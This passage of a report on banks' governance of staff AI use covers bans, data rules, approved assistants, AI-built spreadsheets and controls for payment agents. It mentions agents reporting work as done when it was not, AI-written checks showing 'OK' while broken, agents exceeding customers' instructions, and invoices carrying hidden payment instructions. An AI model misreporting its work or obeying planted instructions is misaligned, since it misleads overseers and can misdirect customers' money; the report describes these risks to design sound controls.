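CB did not disclose in its filing which application the employee used, how many customers were affected, how the bank found out or how long that took. The purpose of the upload is also unclear, though Wilson Sonsini presumes the employee wanted to work more efficiently. Without these facts, nobody outside the bank can tell whether a block, a filter or a better approved tool would have prevented the upload.

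The cost is also uncertain. In July, CB Financial Services (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $4.3 million. Its running costs had risen by $1.6 million in a year, and the incident was not among the reasons it gave, although outsourced information security services accounted for $54,000 of the rise. But the quarter ended only eight weeks after the discovery. According to Wilson Sonsini, several law firms had already announced investigations on behalf of possible claimants, and some state laws let customers claim a fixed sum each without proving harm.

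Rating only the output could easily have missed this upload, so a bank also needs its separate rule on data. If the employee wanted a mailing list tidied, for example, the task would have scored 1 for both difficulty of checking and materiality.

### From blocking ChatGPT to building assistants

Large banks saw this danger early. JPMorgan restricted staff use of ChatGPT in February 2023, less than three months after its release. The decision reportedly followed from the bank's normal controls on outside software, not from a particular leak. Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had also imposed limits by the end of that month, according to press reports at the time.

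The banks then bought or built assistants of their own. In September 2023 Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers one based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered questions using about 100,000 of the bank's documents. In 2024 JPMorgan launched LLM Suite, which gives staff access to outside companies' models through the bank's own system. Goldman Sachs made its assistant available across the firm in June 2025, when about 10,000 employees were already using it.

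By October 2025 these tools had many users. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said about 150,000 people, almost half the staff, used its internal model every week. Citigroup said nearly 180,000 employees had access to its AI tools and had used them almost 7 million times that year. That is about 39 uses per person in nine months, or one a week. Citigroup was still extending access during the year, so the rate was probably higher by the end, but many of those with access can only have used the tools occasionally.

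None of these figures measures how much staff still used personal accounts. An employee may ask the bank's assistant about a policy and a public chatbot about a customer, and the bank will count only the first question.

### Whether bans work

The best-measured ban applied to a country rather than a company. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of software developers in Italy and other European countries, using more than 8,000 accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

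This fits the view that people evade bans, but the researchers could not see whether the developers whose output recovered were evading the block. Some may have gone back to working as they had before. A bank also controls its computers far more tightly than Italy controlled the internet, though it has little control over its employees' own phones.

Bank staff have already ignored a rule about business messages on personal phones. US securities firms must keep copies of written messages about their business. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined the bank another $75 million. For almost three years, staff had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had kept none of these messages. The firm's policy prohibited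 using these channels for business, but managing directors and other senior supervisors who were supposed to enforce the policy had used them too.

By early 2025 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms with failures similar to JPMorgan's and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. The problem was too widespread to blame on a few careless employees. The apps were convenient, and colleagues and clients were already using them.

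The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. A ban on chatbots may be easier to keep, because a banker whose client writes on WhatsApp is under some pressure to reply there, while nobody is waiting for an employee to use a chatbot. But every message has a recipient who may still have a copy, whereas a conversation on a personal AI account can leave the bank with no record and nobody else who saw it. The fines also punished poor record-keeping and supervision, and nobody measured how many messages the firms' policies had prevented.

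David Kuo of Wells Fargo told Communications of the ACM that preventing AI use would be "draconian" and that people would find ways around a block. In the same article, Doug Ross of the consulting firm Capgemini gave the example of a software developer whose employer provides no suitable tool, and who takes out a phone and asks an unapproved one. Both are probably right about short questions, which are easy to retype on a phone. Getting a file of 5,000 customers onto a phone is much harder, so blocking public chatbots on work computers should reduce the largest leaks even if it hardly affects the small ones.

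An invented example shows how the options combine. Suppose employees put customer data into public chatbots 300 times a month.

| What the bank does | Uploads to public chatbots each month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 |
| Blocks public chatbots, which stops two-thirds of uploads | 100 |
| Offers a mediocre approved assistant, which attracts half | 150 |
| Offers the mediocre assistant and blocks the rest | 50 |
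| Offers a good approved assistant, which attracts 90% | 30 |
| Offers the good assistant and blocks the rest | 10 |

On these assumptions, the block prevents 200 uploads if the bank offers nothing else, but only 20 once it has a good assistant. The approved tool therefore prevents most of the uploads that the block would otherwise have prevented. The 100 uploads that continue despite a simple block are also the hardest to find, because staff now make them on personal phones. Real shares could be quite different, and a bank would have to estimate its own.

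Some evidence suggests that staff do move to approved tools. Netskope, a company that sells security software, reported in January 2026 that among AI users at its customers, the share using personal accounts had fallen from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using accounts managed by their employer had risen from 25% to 62%. But the share using both had also risen, from 4% to 9%. Netskope can count only the traffic its software monitors, so staff who moved their personal AI use from a work laptop to a phone would appear to have stopped. Its figures also do not separate the effect of better tools from that of stricter blocking.

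### Bans on particular data and tasks

A ban is much easier to justify when it covers particular data instead of a whole technology. A bank cannot undo an upload, and a single file can cause great harm. Staff can also follow a narrow ban more easily, because they can still use the tool for everything else.

Wilson Sonsini advises companies to classify their customer and employee data and state which classes must never go into outside or unauthorised AI tools. The wording matters. A rule against entering "confidential information" is almost useless in a bank, where nearly everything is confidential. Staff need a list they can apply in a few seconds, such as:

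- Social Security numbers, account numbers and passwords
- any file with records of more than one customer
- financial results that the bank has not yet published
- reports of suspected money laundering

A US bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government must by law keep the report's existence secret from almost everyone outside the bank, including the customer. An employee who pastes such a report into a public chatbot to improve the grammar may be breaking the law.

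A bank can also ban particular tasks. It might prohibit staff from asking any AI assistant, even an approved one, whether to refuse a loan, because the bank must be able to give the applicant the real reasons for a refusal. This ban concerns how the bank makes lending decisions, so better data protection would not remove the need for it.

Data loss prevention software can enforce some of these rules by blocking uploads that look prohibited. But some prohibited data, such as Social Security numbers, is hard to identify. Social Security numbers have nine digits, like the routing numbers that identify US banks, and no check digit to confirm that a number is genuine. A filter that blocked every nine-digit number would constantly interrupt ordinary work.

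The bank can reduce false alarms by having the filter look for words such as "SSN" near the numbers, compare the numbers with its own customer records, or act only when it finds many of them at once. With a limit of 50 numbers, the filter would stop a large customer file but let a single customer's record through. It would also miss a photograph of the screen, or a description detailed enough to identify a customer without a name. Filters therefore work best against the kind of leak that made the Community Bank incident material, if the data goes through a computer the bank monitors.

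Staff can often avoid the problem by removing customer data first. An assistant can usually summarise a loan file just as well if the file refers to "the borrower" and "the guarantor" instead of naming them. A bank could supply a tool that makes these replacements automatically and restores the names in the answer.

### What an approved tool adds

An approved AI tool gives the bank four controls that it lacks when staff use personal accounts. The contract can prohibit training on the bank's data, limit how long the supplier keeps it, and require prompt notice of a breach. Access limits determine who can use the tool and which of the bank's files it can read. Logs record staff's questions and the tool's answers. Data filters can check requests inside the tool, so the bank does not have to intercept traffic to an outside website.

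Each of these needs some work after the bank has signed the contract. An assistant that can search the bank's files will usually find anything its user is allowed to open. Many firms have set those permissions carelessly, which did little harm because nobody knew where to look. With an assistant, an employee could find out what managers earn just by asking. The logs also gather customers' details in one place, so the bank has to protect the logs as carefully as the original records.

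Wilson Sonsini warns against relying on a vendor's security certificates, because a routine update can add AI features that the certificates never covered.

None of the four makes an AI tool's answers correct. In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report that cited academic works that did not exist and quoted an invented passage from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report, through a system that the government department licensed and hosted. That arrangement kept the department's data under its control but did not prevent the false references. Approval may even make the problem worse if staff take it to mean that the bank has checked the tool's accuracy.

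Some staff will also keep using personal accounts, because the approved assistant may run an older model or block certain files, and they know the bank can read what they type into it. In a survey by the AI company Writer, also cited in Communications of the ACM, 35% of employees were paying for the AI tools they used at work. Ross suggests that when a firm sees staff adopting a new tool, it should ask what attracts them and try to meet that need.

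Reviewing AI tools quickly is hard because, as Ross points out, new ones appear while a firm is still reviewing the last one. Similar waits once drove staff to build their own spreadsheets. Alexey Surkov of Deloitte, who advises banks on model risk, recommends giving staff "sandboxes", separate areas where they can experiment without putting real data at risk. A bank could let a small group start testing a new assistant on invented customer data within days, and save the full review for tools that prove useful.

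### Who answers for staff use

In the messaging cases, regulators fined banks for failing to enforce their own rules, and some banks then punished the employees involved. Morgan Stanley reportedly took between a few thousand dollars and more than $1 million from individual employees, depending partly on their seniority and the number of messages they had sent. It is sensible to consider seniority because junior staff copy their managers.

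For AI, the responsibility could be divided as follows.

**The employee** is responsible for what they enter into an AI tool and for any work they sign. "The assistant wrote it" should be no better an excuse than "the spreadsheet calculated it". Holding them responsible is fair only if the bank has explained the rule clearly and supplied a tool that can do the job. The bank shares the blame if it has banned every useful tool and left the deadlines unchanged.

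The manager is responsible for knowing which of the department's regular work depends on AI and for ensuring that someone competent checks it. A manager who praises a report finished in an hour without asking how it was done has probably ignored a sign that the department is using AI.

**The IT department** is responsible for the approved tool's settings, access rights and logs, and for blocks and filters on work computers. It cannot judge whether a credit summary is sound. AIB Capital Markets divided responsibility for spreadsheets in much the same way.

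The risk function sets the classes of use and the list of banned data, and checks a sample of what departments declare. It should not approve individual uses, or managers will treat the risk as somebody else's responsibility.

A vendor is responsible only for what it has promised in the contract, and vendors rarely promise that an AI tool's answers will be accurate. Under the US agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties, using an outside company does not reduce a bank's own responsibility. In the Deloitte case too, the consultants rather than the company that made the model repaid the client.

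JPMorgan can negotiate its terms with an AI company, but a bank as small as Community Bank will usually have to accept the standard contract. Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, reports that community bank executives want regulatory standards to account for the greater risk their banks face as they rely on vendors for AI. With common standards, small banks would not each have to negotiate the same terms, but the standards would not cover applications that employees find online.

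The board answers to shareholders for how the bank governs staff use of AI. Wilson Sonsini expects claims over incidents like the one at Community Bank to depend on whether the company had reasonable AI policies, whether it enforced them, and whether it should also have had technical controls. A written ban without enforcement or technical controls would be a weak defense on the last two points.

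In September 2024 the SEC charged Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, over unrecorded messages but imposed no penalty, because the firm had reported the problem itself, cooperated and fixed it. A bank could treat employees who report their own mistakes in the same way. When an employee uploads data to an AI tool, the first hours may matter a great deal, since the bank can ask the vendor to delete the data only if it knows that the vendor has it.

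### Who pays

Somebody also has to maintain the list of uses, negotiate with suppliers, run the filters and answer questions from staff. At the bank Chambers and Hamill studied, nobody would take on this central role for spreadsheets, and the project ended early.

Wilson Sonsini recommends running AI governance and cybersecurity as one programme, with clear ownership and shared accountability between the two teams. Clear ownership is more important than shared accountability, because teams that share a job can each leave it to the other. One named executive should have the budget and the authority, and a successor should take over the role when that person leaves.

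The bank should probably pay for the approved assistant centrally. If departments paid for their own licences at, say, $30 a month each, a department of 50 people would spend $18,000 a year. A manager under pressure to cut costs could save all of it by giving up the licences, knowing that staff have free chatbots on their phones. The department would keep the saving even though the whole bank would bear the cost of a leak.

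The department should pay for checking, however, because it benefits from the work and can choose whether to use AI for it. If a credit team wants an assistant to draft figures for a regulatory return, it should pay for the testing and the independent reviewer. The team then has a reason to ask whether the assistant still saves money once someone has checked its work. But charging also gives the team a reason not to declare the use, as it did with spreadsheets at AIB Capital Markets, so the bank should make declaration free and have the central team pay for the first assessment.

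## Files written by AI, and agents that act for staff

Banks can govern a spreadsheet written by an AI assistant with controls they already have, because a reviewer can test the file and send it back before anyone uses it. When an agent refunds a customer, the money is gone by the time anyone reads the agent's report, so banks need controls that take effect before the agent acts.

### When an assistant writes the file

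If an accountant asks an AI assistant for a workbook that sorts unpaid invoices by age, or for a macro that builds the monthly report, the result is an EUC application, just as if the accountant had typed every formula. The assistant's answers may vary from one request to the next, but the finished file stays the same, so the bank can list, rate, lock and test it as usual.

Such files are now easy to make. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) gave Anthropic's Excel add-in five written business problems from MBA teaching, each with a simple request for an analysis. The add-in produced a workbook for each within a few minutes, and all five models agreed with solutions that Grossman and Hsu trusted. One problem was to estimate the cost of building a wall, where people often forget to multiply by the size of the crew. That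 problem has been in print since 1998, so the add-in's language model may have been trained on it. But the add-in also solved a problem that Grossman and Hsu believe no language model had been trained on.

A bank should therefore expect more files. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost a third of respondents said their firm had decided against buying a software product because staff could build it themselves with AI coding tools. At Wesleyan's rate of ten minutes per inventory entry, listing a file may now take longer than creating it. The energy company needed three to five days to bring each critical file up to standard. AI can shorten that work by drafting the documentation and the change log, but a person still has to review the file independently.

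The owner may also understand the file less well. In the largest of the five problems, with about 100 numbers, the add-in changed one of the inputs, which altered the result only in the sixth significant digit. When Grossman and Hsu asked why, the add-in gave a technical explanation that Grossman, who knows the subject, did not believe, but that a beginner might have accepted. Grossman and Hsu conclude that the add-in can make an experienced analyst much more productive, but is of doubtful value to a beginner who cannot judge the output.

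They also describe an MBA student who could not get an Excel tool to run and had a free version of Claude write a macro to do the same job. The macro ran on her computer and on Grossman's, but someone still has to compare its results with known answers. In a bank, it would also need an owner who could maintain it.

Wesleyan asked whether a second person could repair each application. For an AI-written file, the bank should ask whether the owner could repair it. A reviewer could pick one input and, before changing it, ask the owner which results will change and in which direction. An owner who cannot answer should not be running a critical application.

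The structure of the file can also cause errors later. The add-in put the whole model into one cell and copied that cell down a table to show how a result changed with different inputs. The tables were accurate in the researchers' tests, but they would stop matching the model if someone changed its logic. Change control for such a file has to cover every copy of the calculation.

Thorne and Collins expect AI to reduce some small slips but to repeat other errors consistently. Suppose 40 branches ask the same assistant for a formula that counts loans more than 90 days late, and every formula it writes also counts loans exactly 90 days late. The branches' figures will agree, so comparing them will not reveal the mistake. People writing 40 formulas by hand might make more mistakes in total, but probably not all the same one. Once somebody finds the error, the bank can search its other files for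 the same formula, which is easier if the inventory records which assistant wrote each file.

### How well AI builds spreadsheets

AI tools score from 16% to 98% on spreadsheet tests, largely because the tests measure different work. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, contains 912 questions from online Excel forums, most of which ask for a single, limited change to a file. AI tools now do this well. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports that an agent his own company built scored 91.25% on a checked set of 400 of these tasks.

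*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), published in June, is much closer to the work of a finance department. Financial experts built complete workbooks from company reports and filings, then removed parts of them or planted errors, and the AI had to restore them. The 321 tasks have an average of 12 sheets and nearly 600 cells to change. Except for charts, a task counts as solved only if every cell matches the experts' version, including the cells that the AI should have left alone. These are the results for the best three of the eight models:

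| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a template | 97 | 53% | 35% | 29% |
| Complete a financial model | 100 | 34% | 33% | 31% |
| Find and repair errors | 100 | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| Draw charts (share of requirements met) | 24 | 63% | 46% | 42% |
| All tasks | 321 | 35% | 27% | 24% |

On financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in about 90% of the cells correctly on average but got only 34% of the workbooks completely right. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over more than 1,000 cells per workbook, it would almost never have produced a perfect one, so the mistakes must cluster in particular files, as people's do. In one banking model, it used textbook formulas that pointed to the wrong rows, and only 4% of the cells were right. Even after an assistant has produced nine good files, the tenth may therefore be far from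 right.

These models are now old. By September, a spreadsheet agent from the Chinese office software WPS led the same test with 50.86%, according to the Chinese news article *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (张, 2026). The article compares the agent only with the three models above, and other tests better show what newer models can do.

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 101 financial workbooks from scratch. The longest would take an experienced person about 33 hours. To pass, a workbook had to have every answer right and meet nearly all of more than 100 professional standards, such as keeping assumptions in one place. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. On numerical answers alone, the top score was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and 45% on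 the hardest.

In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested whether models could answer a professional's question about an existing workbook. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, gave a fully correct answer in 38.3% of attempts. In one task, a model had to list the tenancies whose rent could change within three years. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 missed three tenancies because it did not use a separate sheet of break clauses, where a filter hid one of the three.

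Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best agents scored 98% on 52 everyday tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading the page, and usually still reported the work as done when this happened.

The low scores exaggerate the weakness somewhat. Some of the 129 standards that Poeltl and colleagues used concern details such as aligning numbers to the right, and they do not report how many workbooks by human experts would pass. Garre and colleagues had professionals start from work on which AI models had already failed. A bank can reasonably trust a leading agent with a routine edit, but it should still assume that a complicated new spreadsheet model contains mistakes until someone has tested it.

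The kinds of mistakes agents make are more useful to a reviewer than their scores. Of the leading agents' wrong workbooks, 85% were wrong because the agent had misread the instructions or lacked professional judgement, and 13% because of faults in building or delivering the model. In some workbooks, for example, staff were paid a full monthly salary twice a month. The formulas in such a file can all be consistent with one another, so a reviewer who reads only the formulas may miss the problem. It is better to start by comparing the workbook with the original request.

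The reviewer should also be wary of checks the AI has added. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks whose main error flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In one, the flag counted cells containing the word "FAIL". A broken check showed Excel's #VALUE! error instead, so the count stayed at zero. A reviewer can test the flag by breaking something and seeing whether the flag changes.

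Pass rates depended on the product as well as the model. They differed sharply when the same model ran in a chat product, a coding tool or an Excel add-in, so a bank should test the tool its staff will use.

### Using AI to check spreadsheets

People find only about 60% of planted errors, so even an imperfect AI checker could help. The low 12% score for finding and repairing errors comes from a strict test, in which the model had to find every error in a workbook averaging 21 sheets, correct all the affected cells and change nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6 restored about half of the affected cells overall, and 87% of those with wrong signs, the kind of mistake made at Fidelity's Magellan fund. But no model scored much above 20% on formulas that displayed an Excel error, because the cause was often on another sheet.

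AI does better with a list of things to look for. To grade their workbooks, Poeltl and colleagues built a reviewer on the model GPT-5.6 Sol and compared it with human experts on 12 workbooks and 1,152 judgements. The reviewer missed 11% of the faults the experts found and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the items that were fine, an average of at most two per workbook. But the list mostly covered clarity and maintenance, and a fixed program, not the AI reviewer, checked the final answers.

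Broader judgement is harder for AI. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested recent models on detecting errors in financial documents and found that they had significant difficulty. A bank could therefore have AI look for numbers typed into formulas, missing units and inconsistent columns, and have a person decide whether the workbook answers the right question.

An AI checker is most useful as a second reviewer, though it adds less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first reviewer. The person should review the file before seeing the AI's findings, because it is easy to read a file carelessly once it has "passed". The AI should work on a copy and list suspicious cells rather than fix them, so that any repairs go through change control.

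### Macros and scripts act too

For decades, spreadsheets have caused harm before anyone reviewed them. Thorne and Collins describe how a trader at the power company TransAlta made a cut-and-paste mistake in 2003 that misaligned the company's bids for power contracts. The bids were binding, and the mistake cost $24 million. In 2026, a faulty spreadsheet upload led the city of Austin, Texas, to overpay 675 employees.

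Like AI agents, macros and scripts can act directly. A macro can email statements to 500 customers, which can't be undone, and it usually runs with its user's access rights, as an agent does. Agents and scripts can behave so similarly that a detector confuses them. The bank should control both according to what they can do.

Macros and agents differ mainly in when their steps are decided. A macro's author writes the steps in advance, so a reviewer can read them and test the macro on old data. An agent's language model chooses each step as it works, depending partly on what it has just read. A successful test therefore covers only the steps the agent took during that test, and an unusual invoice may later lead to different ones. The invoice might even contain hidden instructions to pay another account, which a conventional macro would treat as data and ignore.

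Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, adds that an agent may do something unexpected to achieve the goal it was given. This is hard to spot in real time, and the problems can compound if the agent keeps working in the bank's systems.

An agent's flexibility can also prevent errors. If one row of a file has moved, a macro may pay every customer the amount due to the next one on the list, while an agent might detect that the names and amounts do not match. When the work is the same every day, a bank can have an AI assistant write a script and then run it without the assistant.

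### What agents have done at banks

The bank incidents reported in 2026 mostly involve agents acting for customers rather than employees. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) summarises an October investigation by the news site Axios. Customers had generally given the agents access and login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions.

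According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), several of the largest US banks settled within a week on the same limit for outside agents, which may see a customer's accounts but may not move money on their own.

Speakers at a June conference said that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer, as Pape (2026) reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Employees' agents raise a similar problem. If an analyst's agent uses the analyst's login, the bank's systems will record everything the agent does as the analyst's work.

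There is less evidence on how well banks control their own agents. Daya writes that a team can put an agent to work within hours or days. It also cites Deloitte research in which only 21% of organisations had a mature way of governing agents that act on their own. Daya has a product to sell, and "mature" is a matter of opinion. But if teams at a bank can set up agents that fast, a yearly inventory check is far too slow.

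### Controls for a payment-reconciliation agent

In an invented example, an analyst at a bank checks about 1,000 loan repayments against the amounts due each morning and finds around 20 that do not match. For each one, the analyst finds the reason, corrects the ledger, writes to the customer and refunds any overpayment. The analyst sets up an agent to do all this and gives it the analyst's own login, which can open any customer's account and release payments of up to £250,000.

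One morning a business customer owes £84,000 and pays exactly that. The agent misreads the amount due as £48,000, refunds £36,000 and reports that it has dealt with every item. A reviewer who reads the report that afternoon can ask for the money back but cannot stop the payment. The bank could have given the agent much less freedom:

| Step | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
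| Compare payments with amounts due | Read both lists | Nothing |
| Find the reason for a difference | Read the records of unmatched customers | Looking at any other customer |
| Correct the ledger | Prepare the entry | Posting it |
| Write to the customer | Draft the message | Sending it |
| Refund an overpayment | Refund up to £200, and £2,000 a day in total | Any larger refund |

**Access.** The agent should have its own account with only the rights in the table. It doesn't need access to 40,000 other customers' records or permission to email any address. A separate account also lets the bank distinguish the agent's actions from the analyst's.

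The agent needs a daily limit on total refunds as well as a limit on each one. If a fault made it treat all 1,000 repayments as overpayments, refunds of £200 each would come to £200,000, but the daily limit would stop it after ten. Allowing refunds only to the account the money came from would also block a hidden instruction to pay somebody else. The payment system has to enforce these limits, because a misunderstanding or a hidden command could override them if they appeared only in the agent's instructions.

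**Approval.** An approval rule would have held the £36,000 refund until a colleague who had not set up the agent had checked it. The colleague needs to see the payment and the amount due in the original records, because a summary by the agent would repeat the misread figure. Approval works only if there are few enough requests for people to check each one. At four minutes each, five requests a day take 20 minutes, but checking all 1,000 matches would take about 67 hours, and people would start approving them without reading them.

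The ledger entry is easier to reverse than the refund, so a bank could later let the agent post small corrections without approval. The bank should still consider who might use a wrong balance before someone reverses the entry. Just before the accounts close, even an easily reversed correction may need approval.

**Logs.** The bank should collect logs from the payment system, ledger and email server as well as the agent, because an agent may report a task as done when it is not. The logs should show which records the agent read, what it did, what it was allowed to do at the time and who approved it. Daya observes that many banks can describe what an agent did, but fewer can show that it had the authority to do it or that the right person reviewed the result.

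Anyone running the payments desk should be able to disable the agent's account at once, without waiting for the analyst or messaging the agent to stop. Holding each refund for 30 minutes before release would give staff time to cancel it. After a stop, someone must check for unfinished work, such as a refund that has gone out without a matching ledger entry. The bank should practise both steps before it needs them.

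Someone other than the analyst should still compare the day's total refunds with the overpayments in the original records. Otherwise, many mistakes below the £200 limit could continue for months. At the full £2,000 a day, 20 working days of wrong refunds would cost £40,000.

Banks already use most of these controls on their own staff. Junior employees have payment limits, and a second person approves large transfers. In their 1988 statement, the supervisors recommended a similar review for user-built programs with a direct monetary effect. Banks now also need to give software its own identity and limits, separate from those of the person who set it up.

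The bank can set up this account only for an agent it knows about. If the analyst lets an undeclared agent use their login, the agent gets the analyst's £250,000 authority. The best protection is therefore a rule in the payment system that applies to everyone, such as requiring a second person to approve any refund above £200. That rule would catch the £36,000 mistake whether the analyst, a macro or an undeclared agent had entered it.

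### How quickly unapproved tools could multiply

A spreadsheet does not normally build other spreadsheets, but an agent can write scripts, schedule tasks and even set up other agents. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show what this could do to the number of unapproved tools in a firm:

X(t+1) = (1 − d + sf) X(t) + rA(t)

The terms are:

- **X(t)** is the number of unapproved tools in month t, such as scripts, automations and connections between programs.
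- **d** is the share of them that disappear each month, because the firm removes them or staff stop using them.
- **f** is the share of the tools that can themselves act as agents.
- **s** is the number of new tools that each of those creates per month.
- **A(t)** is the number of employees using an unapproved agent in month t.
- **r** is the number of tools that each of those employees creates per month with an agent's help.

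The product sf is the rate at which the existing tools reproduce. If d is 0.05 and sf is 0.10, the stock grows by 5% a month (1 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.05) and doubles in about 14 months, even if employees create no more tools themselves.

If d rises to 0.15, the multiplier falls to 0.95 and the total settles down. It stops changing when the tools that disappear equal the new ones:

(d − sf) X = rA, so X = rA / (d − sf)

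With r at 0.5 and every employee using an agent, that is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10 tools per employee. For a firm with 1,000 employees, all using agents from the start, and 1,000 unapproved tools, the model gives:

| After | d = 0.05 | d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9,800 | 5,100 |
| 2 years | 25,500 | 7,400 |
| 5 years | 195,000 | 9,600 |

Canale and Soulis chose the values to show how the model behaves, so these figures are not forecasts. They know of no measurement of s, and the real rate could be close to zero. The model also assumes that growth never slows, but a firm would run out of useful tasks, computing budget and attention long before it had 195 tools per employee.

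The two cases would also be hard to tell apart in the first year, when both totals rise quickly, mainly because employees are creating tools. A bank whose count grew fivefold or tenfold in a year could not conclude from the growth alone that agents were creating more agents. To find out, it would have to record whether a person or an agent created each new tool.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Improving the approved tools reduces A, tightening access rights reduces both r and s, and finding and removing old tools raises d. With the values above, the total falls to 10 tools per employee if the bank triples d from 0.05 to 0.15, or if it leaves d at 0.05 and prevents agents from creating further tools on their own, which makes s zero. The second remedy is probably cheaper for agents the bank knows about, because it can deny their accounts the right to schedule tasks or create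 new accounts, but it still has to find the other agents.
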